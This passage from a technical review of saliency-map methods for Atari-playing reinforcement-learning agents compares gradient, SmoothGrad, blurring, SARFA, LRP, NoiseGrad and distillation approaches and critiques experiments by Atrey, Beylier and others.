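An object's share of the saliency can help us choose which object to change, but it doesn't tell us how large the effect will be. As in the infidelity measure, the predicted effect is the sum of each pixel's signed score times its change in brightness. If half the brick pixels have a derivative of 1 and the other half −1, the bricks have a large share, but the predicted effect of brightening them all equally is zero.

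### Claims without experiments

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps of game-playing agents. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers in a pool of 90. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence, and none of those three was among the 21 based on gradient maps.

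Annasamy and Sycara (2019) ran two of the three tests in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. To test this, they placed an extra pellet beside a path the agent knew from training. The agent ignored the pellet and kept to its usual route.

Many of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver in Seaquest but mistook it for an enemy, and it is unclear what result could prove this wrong. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend that claims follow a fixed form, naming the salient object, the representation the agent has supposedly learned, and the behaviour that representation leads to. Each part must be specific enough for an experiment to contradict it.

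They also distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion alters pixels without altering the state of the game, as most saliency methods do. A semantics-preserving change alters the state but keeps the relationship of interest, for example by mirroring the whole scene. A "fat-hand" change accidentally alters other relevant things too. For example, moving the paddle to test whether its position matters also changes its distance from the ball.

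### Moving a tunnel, a score and some enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses on actor-critic agents that play Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly. For each hypothesis, they made raw gradient maps, maps that measure the effect of blurring parts of the frame, and object maps, which measure the effect of masking whole objects. They did not test SmoothGrad.

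The first hypothesis was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, the gaps in the wall that let the ball reach the top. Greydanus and colleagues had suggested that an agent learns the value of tunnelling during training, because their maps showed the critic's saliency in the upper left corner. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, expecting the saliency to follow the tunnel, but it weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the other side as well did not restore the original pattern.

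This is good evidence that the agent has no general ability to recognise tunnels. It doesn't show that the original map was wrong, because the agent may have learned to aim at a tunnel in one particular place. Atrey and colleagues also measured where the saliency appeared, not where the agent sent the ball. Counting how often the ball entered the shifted tunnel would have tested the agent's behaviour.

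In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, usually because the agent died sooner, but the saliency on the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in normal games.

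They count this as a mismatch between map and behaviour. They are partly right, because the saliency map did not show which alteration would hurt the agent most. But the map did highlight the score display, and altering the display hurt the agent, so the map correctly identified a region that mattered.

For the raw gradient maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was 0.26 to 0.29 for the three alterations with reported values, so one explains at most about 8% of the variation in the other. For the object maps, the main text describes all but one of the four correlations as insignificant, but the appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values match a calculation that treats 1,000 successive time steps as independent observations. An agent's total reward barely changes from one step to the next, so the evidence is much weaker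 than the p-values imply.

The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. In ordinary play, the blurring maps modestly supported this, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation largely disappeared. The object maps showed no clear effect either. For the raw gradient maps, the table lists a slope, correlation and p-value of exactly zero for all five enemies. A correlation of zero should have a p-value of 1, so these values look more like an error in the analysis than a finding.

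None of the three hypotheses held up as stated. Atrey and colleagues chose unusual, interesting or popular behaviours to test and measured the agent's performance in only one case, so the results don't give an error rate for saliency maps. Their conclusion that maps are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them seems fair on this evidence.

### Object profiles for four kinds of agent

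Beylier and colleagues connected saliency to behaviour on a larger scale, and included SmoothGrad. Their study appeared in November 2025, and a revised version followed in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Two of the algorithms, A2C and PPO, are actor-critic. The other two, DQN and QR-DQN, are value-based, meaning that they choose actions by Q-value. QR-DQN estimates a range of possible rewards for each action instead of only the average.

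For every agent, they computed an object-level profile from 50 labelled frame stacks, each with all the objects visible and none overlapping. The profile starts from the last hidden layer:

h(o) = average over frames of Σ R_k · S_k(o)

Here R_k is the relevance of hidden unit k to the output, and S_k(o) is the total saliency of object o in the map for that unit. The sum covers the units that together account for 90% of the relevance. This formula is for LRP, the paper's main method.

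They repeated key results with raw gradient maps, SmoothGrad and a method that blurs parts of the frame. Their SmoothGrad maps weighted every hidden unit equally and used 20 noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Both numbers are the defaults in Zennit, the software library they used, and neither is adjusted for the ball's small size.

Early in training on Breakout, the shares of the bricks and the score display fell for all four algorithms while those of the ball and paddle rose, before the agents' scores improved noticeably. Later, the bricks' share climbed back to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO. The profiles also differed between algorithms in the other three games.

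### Recolouring the bricks

These profiles imply that a change to the bricks should hurt the value-based agents most. Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour and computed

Δr = (score with new colours − normal score) / normal score

from ten episodes per agent, repeating the test after every million training steps. A value of −1 means that the agent scored nothing. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which together cover a similar number of pixels.

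| Agents | Bricks' share (LRP) | Δr, bricks recoloured | Δr, score display and wall recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN and QR-DQN | about 60% | approaching −1 | no measurable effect |
| A2C and PPO | about 20% | about 0 | no measurable effect |

The control rules out the possibility that the value-based agents fail whenever a large area of the screen changes colour. But the result doesn't show what these agents use the bricks for. They might aim at particular bricks, or the unfamiliar brightness might disrupt their estimates. In either case their play depends on those pixels, as the profile implied.

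DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, whereas A2C and PPO learn from recent play. When Beylier and colleagues varied the size of this buffer, the bricks' share of the saliency for DQN agents rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones. The agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Because saliency and behaviour changed together within a single algorithm, the link between them is not just a coincidental difference between algorithms.

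Beylier and colleagues compared the four saliency methods using five agents per algorithm. All four methods showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied strongly on the bricks. But for A2C and PPO, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more importance than the other three did. Someone with only the SmoothGrad maps could have expected recolouring to hurt those agents too, but it did not. Smoothing therefore preserved the largest difference between the algorithms but made the maps of individual A2C and PPO agents misleading.

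### A choice between two balls

Beylier and colleagues also built three versions of Pong. The first had one ball. The second added a ball that brought no reward, and in the third the agent earned a point for hitting the added ball and lost one for missing it. They trained A2C agents on each version and then gave 20 agents per version 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both.

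Agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of saliency. New agents trained with the balls' colours swapped showed the same pattern of shares, so the larger share did not simply go to the brighter ball. All four saliency methods ranked the two balls in the same order, although LRP separated them most clearly. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, a 2024 workshop paper, had already linked saliency to behaviour on three versions of Pong.

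This is an easier test than recolouring the bricks, because anyone who knows the rewards can guess which ball an agent will prefer without looking at a map. The version with an unrewarded ball is more informative, because its agents' maps still showed some saliency on that ball and the agents hit it in some trials. A harder test would compare agents trained on the same version and check whether those with more saliency on the second ball choose it more often.

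In a third set of experiments, a simulated arm had to press the button that matched a displayed colour. LRP profiles suggested that agents relied more on sensing the arm's position than on vision. Buttons had more saliency in the maps of agents trained with moving buttons, but those agents had learned a different task, so their maps are only indirect evidence about the original agents. Beylier and colleagues repeated this comparison with the raw gradient but not with SmoothGrad. The raw gradient results were in the same direction, but without a conclusive statistical test.

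### Why SmoothGrad may have overrated the bricks

Beylier and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad is noisier than the other methods, so saliency from the ball or the score display can spread into the bricks, where the averaging amplifies it. As a description of how SmoothGrad works, this can't be right. SmoothGrad averages over input values, not across the screen, so it never passes one pixel's score to its neighbours. Nor can averaging amplify a score, because

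|mean(g)| ≤ mean(|g|)

for the gradients g at any pixel. If the bricks' share is higher than in the raw gradient map, either the noisy frames have larger gradients on the bricks or the gradients on other objects have shrunk.

Noise could increase the gradients on the bricks by activating hidden units. The ball travels among the bricks during play, so the network may well have units that detect a ball there. Random specks can activate some of these units while the real ball is elsewhere, and the map then shows sensitivity to a ball where there is none. Saliency would appear to spread from the ball to the bricks, which may be what Beylier and colleagues saw.

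Noise could also hide the ball, which would raise the other objects' shares of the saliency because the shares must add up to 100%. Suppose the ball has 50% of the saliency, the bricks 20%, and the paddle and score display 15% each. If the ball's saliency falls by four fifths and the other objects' saliency stays the same, the bricks' share rises from 20% to 33%.

Sampling error could also explain why a map scores the bricks above the ball. Suppose 1,000 brick pixels have gradients with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the noisy copies, while four ball pixels have a mean gradient of 20. With 20 copies, the average absolute score of a brick pixel is 0.80/√20 = 0.18, so the bricks total about 180 and the ball 80. With 2,000 copies, the bricks' total would be only about 18.

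But the raw gradient map is also grainy. If the gradients on the bricks vary as much from pixel to pixel in a clean frame as they do between noisy copies, the bricks' total in the raw map is about 800. Sampling error can therefore explain why the bricks scored higher under SmoothGrad than under the raw gradient only if noise makes the gradients there at least √20, or about 4.5, times as large. So sampling error is probably not the main cause, unless the noise greatly disturbs the network.

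The choice of target output complicates the comparison with behaviour. In A2C and PPO agents, the actor and the critic share the hidden layer that Beylier and colleagues mapped. The critic's output should depend on the bricks, because the remaining bricks determine how many points the agent can still earn. But after training, the critic does not affect the agent's moves. A map of the shared layer could therefore correctly highlight bricks that matter only to the critic's output, and recolouring them would not hurt the agent's play.

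The recolouring results therefore contradict the claim that these agents' moves depend heavily on the bricks' colour, but they don't prove that the networks ignore the bricks. An agent might use the positions of the gaps and still cope with any brick colour. Removing or shifting some bricks would test that.

Three changes to the calculation would help separate these explanations. Averaging over more noisy copies should reduce sampling error, and using a smaller σ should reduce the effects of noise on the network. Computing the map for the actor's output instead of the hidden layer would remove anything that only the critic uses.

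### Saliency on the background

In the custom Pong games, Beylier and colleagues also measured how much saliency fell outside the labelled objects, using 50 agents per version. The raw gradient, SmoothGrad and the blurring method each put more than 60% of their saliency on the background. LRP put the most on the objects, and the researchers took this as support for choosing LRP.

A map with 60% of its saliency on the background can still favor the objects, because the background fills most of the screen. If the objects covered 5% of the frame, a uniform map would put 95% of its saliency on the background. A map that put 60% there would make the average object pixel about 13 times as bright as the average background pixel. Empty space can also matter to an agent, since a ball may appear there. The background share alone therefore doesn't prove whether a map is faithful.

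At σ = 0.1, most of the saliency lay outside the objects in both the raw map and the SmoothGrad map. This counts against the simple argument for SmoothGrad that cleaner maps should concentrate on the objects. Smoothing was not the original cause, since most of the saliency was already outside them in the raw map.

The same three methods gave the agent's own score display more saliency than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues think saliency from the paddle may end up on the score when the paddle is near the top wall. This makes sense for the blurring method, which changes a whole patch at once and can affect both objects, but less sense for the two gradient methods, which compute a separate derivative for every pixel. Freezing the displayed score while the agent plays would show whether the agent uses it.

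### Object size and labels

Adding up saliency gives large objects higher scores, because 1,000 faint brick pixels can total more than four bright ball pixels. Atrey and colleagues instead averaged the saliency over a box around each object. This removes the advantage of size but lowers the scores of objects that fill little of their box. For example, a four-pixel ball would fill only 8% of a 7×7 box, the size they used for enemies in Amidar. Reporting both the sum and the average per labelled pixel makes it easier to spot a result that depends on how the saliency was combined.

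Beylier and colleagues doubled the ball's size in custom Pong and left the paddles unchanged. The ball's share was already much higher before training began, so part of a large object's share can come from its size and the untrained network. The larger ball also affected the agents' learning, since they mastered the game in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million. This experiment used only LRP and three agents per setting, so the size of the bias for SmoothGrad is unknown. Comparing each share with that of the same network before training would better show how much comes from learning.

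The results also depend on which objects someone labels. When Beylier and colleagues deliberately introduced labelling errors in a simulated driving task, missing objects distorted the profile most with coarse labels, while swapped labels distorted it most with very fine ones. Some important information belongs to no object. For example, a Breakout agent needs the ball's direction and its distance from the paddle, but a profile can only give separate shares to the ball and the paddle.

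The most important gap for SmoothGrad is that Beylier and colleagues tried only one noise scale, σ = 0.1. That may be too high for games with a small ball, and we don't know whether maps made with σ = 0.01 or 0.02 would also overstate the bricks' importance. Testing this would not require any more games, because the score an agent loses after recolouring does not depend on how we compute its map. We could compute the bricks' share for the same agents at several values of σ, including zero, and check at which value it best predicts their losses.

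## Other ways to get a cleaner map

Raising σ to clean up a grainy map is the wrong remedy if the agent then chooses a different action in many of the noisy copies. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiseGrad* that the usual 10–20% noise pushes images across a classifier's decision boundary and significantly lowers its accuracy. They suspect that this is partly why SmoothGrad works, because copies that land near the boundary have steep gradients and strengthen the signal. Although this may help to outline an object in a photograph, it doesn't explain why an agent chose its move.

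Raising σ is also wrong if the smoothed map fails a test that the raw map passes. Suppose deleting pixels in the raw map's order lowers the target output sooner than deleting bright pixels at random, but this advantage disappears when the map is smoothed with σ = 0.03. Sampling error can scramble the ranking, so the test is worth repeating with several hundred noisy copies. If the advantage does not return, the smoothing itself is the cause, and the remedy is a smaller σ or a different method.

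### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues objected to gradient maps because a gradient can point towards changes that have no physical meaning. Following it tends to lead away from realistic frames. They instead removed information from one small patch of the frame and measured how much the agent's output changed. For a patch centred on a given pixel, the altered frame is

I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · A

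where I is the newest frame, A is a copy blurred with a Gaussian filter (standard deviation 3 pixels), and M is a mask that fades out from the centre of the patch (standard deviation 5 pixels). The patch then gets two scores:

policy score = ½ · ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

value score = ½ · (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here z is the list of the actor's scores before the softmax, and V is the state value.

If the mask equals 1 at its centre, blurring a 2×2 ball that is 0.6 brighter than the background leaves a smear only about 0.04 brighter. This almost erases the ball without adding specks elsewhere, so blurring can reveal that an agent relies on the ball even where the gradient is close to zero.

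To save time, Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction. An 84×84 frame then has 289 patches, and each needs a forward pass but no backward pass. The map is too coarse to separate a ball from the bricks around it. Blurring a black area also leaves it black, so the middle of a wide gap in the wall always scores zero.

Greydanus and colleagues' agents received one frame at a time and had a memory. In Pong, the map hardly highlighted the ball while the agent was positioning its paddle. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent, but blurring the newest frame would also have little effect on an agent that remembers the ball's path. For an agent with a four-frame stack, blurring only the newest frame leaves the ball visible in the other three, so it is better to blur the patch in all four.

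The best evidence for the method comes from the hint pixels. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents with hints they could learn to read and control agents with random hints. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games they tried. They also asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. Eleven chose the control agent after watching plain videos, and 18 chose it after watching videos with maps added. The students always watched the plain videos first and never saw gradient maps, so the survey doesn't show that blurring helps people more than a gradient does. Huber and colleagues later found that the map hardly depends on the output layer's weights, which is a fault in the method.

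### Isolating the chosen action

The policy score has another weakness, which is that it adds up changes to all the actions. If a blur lowers every score equally, the patch lights up although the policy stays the same. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA to avoid this. It starts from the Q-values and turns them into probabilities with a softmax, then measures the fall in the chosen action's probability:

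Δp = P(chosen action, clean frame) − P(chosen action, altered frame)

A second term checks whether the blur also rearranges the other actions. SARFA applies a softmax to their Q-values alone and computes D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results for the two frames. D is zero if the other actions keep their relative probabilities and grows as these change. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

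K = 1/(1 + D)

score = 2 · K · Δp / (K + Δp)

The agent that moves left in the earlier example shows the difference. In this invented case, blurring some bricks lowers all four Q-values by 0.5, and blurring the ball lowers only the Q-value of moving left:

| Input | Left | Nothing | Launch | Right | Half the summed squares | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frame | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.0 | – | – |
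| Bricks blurred | 9.7 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ball blurred | 9.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 0.045 | 0.11 |

The sum of squares ranks the bricks far above the ball, even though the agent's choice changes only when the ball is blurred. SARFA ranks the ball above the bricks.

The K term affects the score less than its description suggests, because when Δp is small, the harmonic mean is close to 2Δp whatever K is. Halving K for the ball would lower its score only from 0.11 to 0.10. The softmax has a larger effect because it makes the score depend on the scale of the Q-values. Multiplying all the rewards, and therefore the Q-values, by ten would leave the agent's actions unchanged but raise the ball's score from 0.11 to 0.65.

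It is also debatable whether K should lower the score at all. Suppose an agent goes left because there is an enemy on the right. Removing the enemy raises the Q-value of going right. This changes the balance among the actions other than going left, so SARFA gives the enemy a lower score. But someone who asks why the agent didn't go right would want the map to highlight the enemy.

Puri and colleagues measured SARFA's usefulness only on chess. They gave 40 players 15 puzzles each, and the players solved 57% of puzzles without a map, 72% with SARFA's map and 41% with a map made by Greydanus and colleagues' method. They solved only 25% with a map that scored each piece by the fall in the chosen move's Q-value, although the paper's text describes those maps as marginally better than none. These results show which maps help people find a good move, but a map can do that without reflecting what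 the chess program relied on. For Atari, the paper has only example pictures. Huber and colleagues' insertion test provides stronger evidence there, and SARFA did best in it when the test measured the advantage and used black replacements.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA cannot show the importance of an empty space, that removing objects can create impossible states, and that it treats each feature separately. If the agent can work out where the ball is going from either of two patches, blurring only one may have no effect, so the map would highlight neither.

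Recent work on agents tends to reuse these methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both, and Beylier and colleagues used blurring as one of their checks.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the target output as the total relevance and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. Sarpong and Commey give the basic rule as

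R_i = Σ_j (x_i · w_ij / Σ_k x_k · w_kj) · R_j

where x_i is the value of input i, w_ij is its weight into unit j, and R_j is that unit's relevance. If two inputs contribute 2 and −0.5 to a unit with a relevance of 1.5, they receive 2 and −0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

The rule produces very large relevance values when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 2.00 and −1.99 and the unit's relevance is 1, the inputs receive 200 and −199. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents this. In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives the gradient multiplied by the input, so a black pixel with a value of zero gets no relevance.

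For their Atari agents, Beylier and colleagues used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes relevance only through positive contributions. In the first layer, they distributed relevance in proportion to the squared weights, ignoring the pixel values. Black pixels can therefore receive relevance, but so can pixels that had no effect on the decision. The rule spreads each filter's relevance over its 8×8 patch of pixels in the same pattern wherever the ball is, so a map that looks sharp may be less precise than it seems.

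Keeping only positive contributions can also make the maps for different actions alike. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) describes an LRP pass as multiplication by one matrix per layer, with columns that sum to 1 if the rule conserves relevance. Suppose every layer has two units and the matrix

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
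| To unit 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If all the relevance starts at unit 1, the split between the two units is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 to 0.48 after two and 0.504 to 0.496 after three. Relevance that starts at unit 2 approaches the same even split, so after a few layers the map hardly depends on which output it began from. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) proves that the positive-only rule converges in this way. It also finds the same tendency in common versions that include some negative contributions, though the basic rule does not converge.

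According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), filtering out negative values aligns the map with the input. Such maps look clean and do well in tests that cover parts of the image, but they change little when researchers randomise the model's weights. LRP's success in Helmboldt's deletion test should therefore be checked with a randomisation test.

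Atari networks have only about five layers, which leaves less room for convergence. Beylier and colleagues computed their LRP profiles on a fixed set of frames throughout training, so the large changes they saw must have come from the weights. The profiles also matched how the agents responded to recoloured bricks. But Beylier and colleagues did not compare maps for different actions on the same frame, which we need to do to explain why an agent went left.

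### Adding noise to the weights

NoiseGrad leaves the frame alone and adds noise to the network. Bykov and colleagues multiply every weight by its own random factor, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation σ_w, compute a gradient map, and average the maps of M such altered networks:

NoiseGrad map = (1/M) · [∇f(x; W₁) + ∇f(x; W₂) + … + ∇f(x; W_M)]

FusionGrad also adds noise to the input and averages over every combination of N noisy inputs and M noisy networks. Bykov and colleagues found that 10 noisy inputs and 10 noisy networks were enough. With those numbers, NoiseGrad takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, and FusionGrad takes 100 of each.

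For a Breakout agent, the attraction is that the ball stays sharp and the background stays black. But a network with altered weights may play badly too. For classifiers, Bykov and colleagues recommend raising σ_w until accuracy has lost about 5% of its lead over chance. An agent's game score could take the place of accuracy:

relative loss = 1 − (score with noisy weights − random player's score) / (normal score − random player's score)

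If an agent normally scores 380 and a random player scores 2, a 5% loss means a score of about 361. For FusionGrad, the recommended approach is to find the two noise scales separately and then halve both.

They tested the methods on classifiers of handwritten digits placed over random photographs, so that the background carried no information about the digit:

| Map | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) |
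|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

Steadiness improved the most, while faithfulness rose only slightly compared with a standard deviation of about 0.15 for each method. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a game-playing agent. Even if the method worked for one, the map would describe the average behaviour of a group of similar networks, so it might not show a peculiarity of the one agent someone is debugging.

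### Changing the agent

Another approach is to train an agent whose raw gradient map is clean to begin with. Smilkov and colleagues trained classifiers on noisy images and found that their maps looked cleaner. Using noise both in training and in SmoothGrad gave the cleanest maps, though they judged this only by eye. A short calculation suggests why. If the network is linear near the input x and trains on a squared error with target y, then

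E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] = (f(x) − y)² + σ² · ‖∇f(x)‖²

so training with noise penalises large gradients. It also accustoms the network to noisy frames, which could make a larger σ acceptable for SmoothGrad. For Breakout, the small ball remains a problem.

In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022; journal version 2023), Xing, Nagata and colleagues penalised gradients directly. They made blurring maps of frames from the play of a trained agent, the teacher. They then trained a new network, the student, to match the teacher's action probabilities and to have small gradients wherever the teacher's blurring map scored below 0.1 of its maximum.

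The slow blurring step happens only before training. In a driving task with a new frame every 0.05 seconds, a blurring map took 0.97 seconds to compute, while the student's gradient map took 0.0021 seconds. The students performed about as well as their teachers, including on Breakout, where the teacher averaged 320 points. In the two tasks where Xing and colleagues tested attacks, small adversarial changes also affected the students less than their teachers.

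The evidence that Xing and colleagues' maps are more faithful is weak. In a task where an agent had to fetch a green object, they assumed that the agent and the object were important and that empty tiles were not. They then measured how well each map separated the two groups, with 1 as a perfect score. The student's map scored 0.997 and the teacher's raw gradient map scored 0.840. But training had suppressed the student's gradients where the blurring maps were dark, which included the empty tiles. Guided backpropagation scored 0.993 on the original agent, although it had failed the original randomisation test. Their "Smooth Gradient" method scored 0.991, but it averages guided backpropagation maps, so its score is not evidence about ordinary SmoothGrad.

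Their choice of target output is another problem. They take the gradient of each action's probability, weight it by that probability and add the results. With two actions of probabilities p and 1 − p, this gives

|(2p − 1) · ∂p/∂x|

which is zero when p = 0.5, even if the pixel could tip the choice either way. The target measures how certain the agent is, so it says little about why it prefers one action to the other.

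In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) built the saliency map into the agent. They added a module that assigns an importance to each position in the last convolutional layer, and trained it with the rest of the network on six Atari games. On Breakout, the new agents averaged 624 points, compared with 618 for ordinary agents. Computing the map takes only a forward pass, but each position in that layer covers 36×36 pixels of the frame, so the map cannot pick out the ball. The researchers also judged the maps by how closely they matched human gaze, but an agent need not rely on the parts of the frame that people look at.

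All these maps explain the new agent. As in the retraining tests, a student can choose the same actions as its teacher for different reasons, for example by reading the hint pixels instead of following the ball. Retraining therefore suits a developer who will use the new agent and can test it from scratch, but it can't explain why an existing agent made a particular move.

### Comparing the methods

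The pass counts below are for one 84×84 frame stack, with the settings given above. The methods in the last three rows also require training a new agent, which the counts don't include.

| Method | Passes per frame | What the map is faithful to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | tiny changes to this frame | grain, and saturated outputs |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 50 forward, 50 backward | the response to noise of scale σ | the agent can't play on the noisy frames |
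| Patch blurring | 290 forward | the loss of detail in one patch | effects shared by all actions |
| SARFA | 290 forward | the loss of detail, where it makes the chosen action less likely | dependence on the scale of the Q-values |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | the shares that its rules assign | similar maps for different actions |
| NoiseGrad | 10 forward, 10 backward | the average of similar networks | loss of the agent's own peculiarities |
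| FusionGrad | 100 forward, 100 backward | the average of similar networks on noisy frames | the risks of both kinds of noise |
| Training with noise | 1 forward, 1 backward | tiny changes, for the new agent | a small ball lost in the noise |
| Distillation with penalised gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | tiny changes, for the new agent | errors copied from the blurring maps |
| Built-in attention | 1 forward | the importance the module assigns | a map too coarse for small objects |
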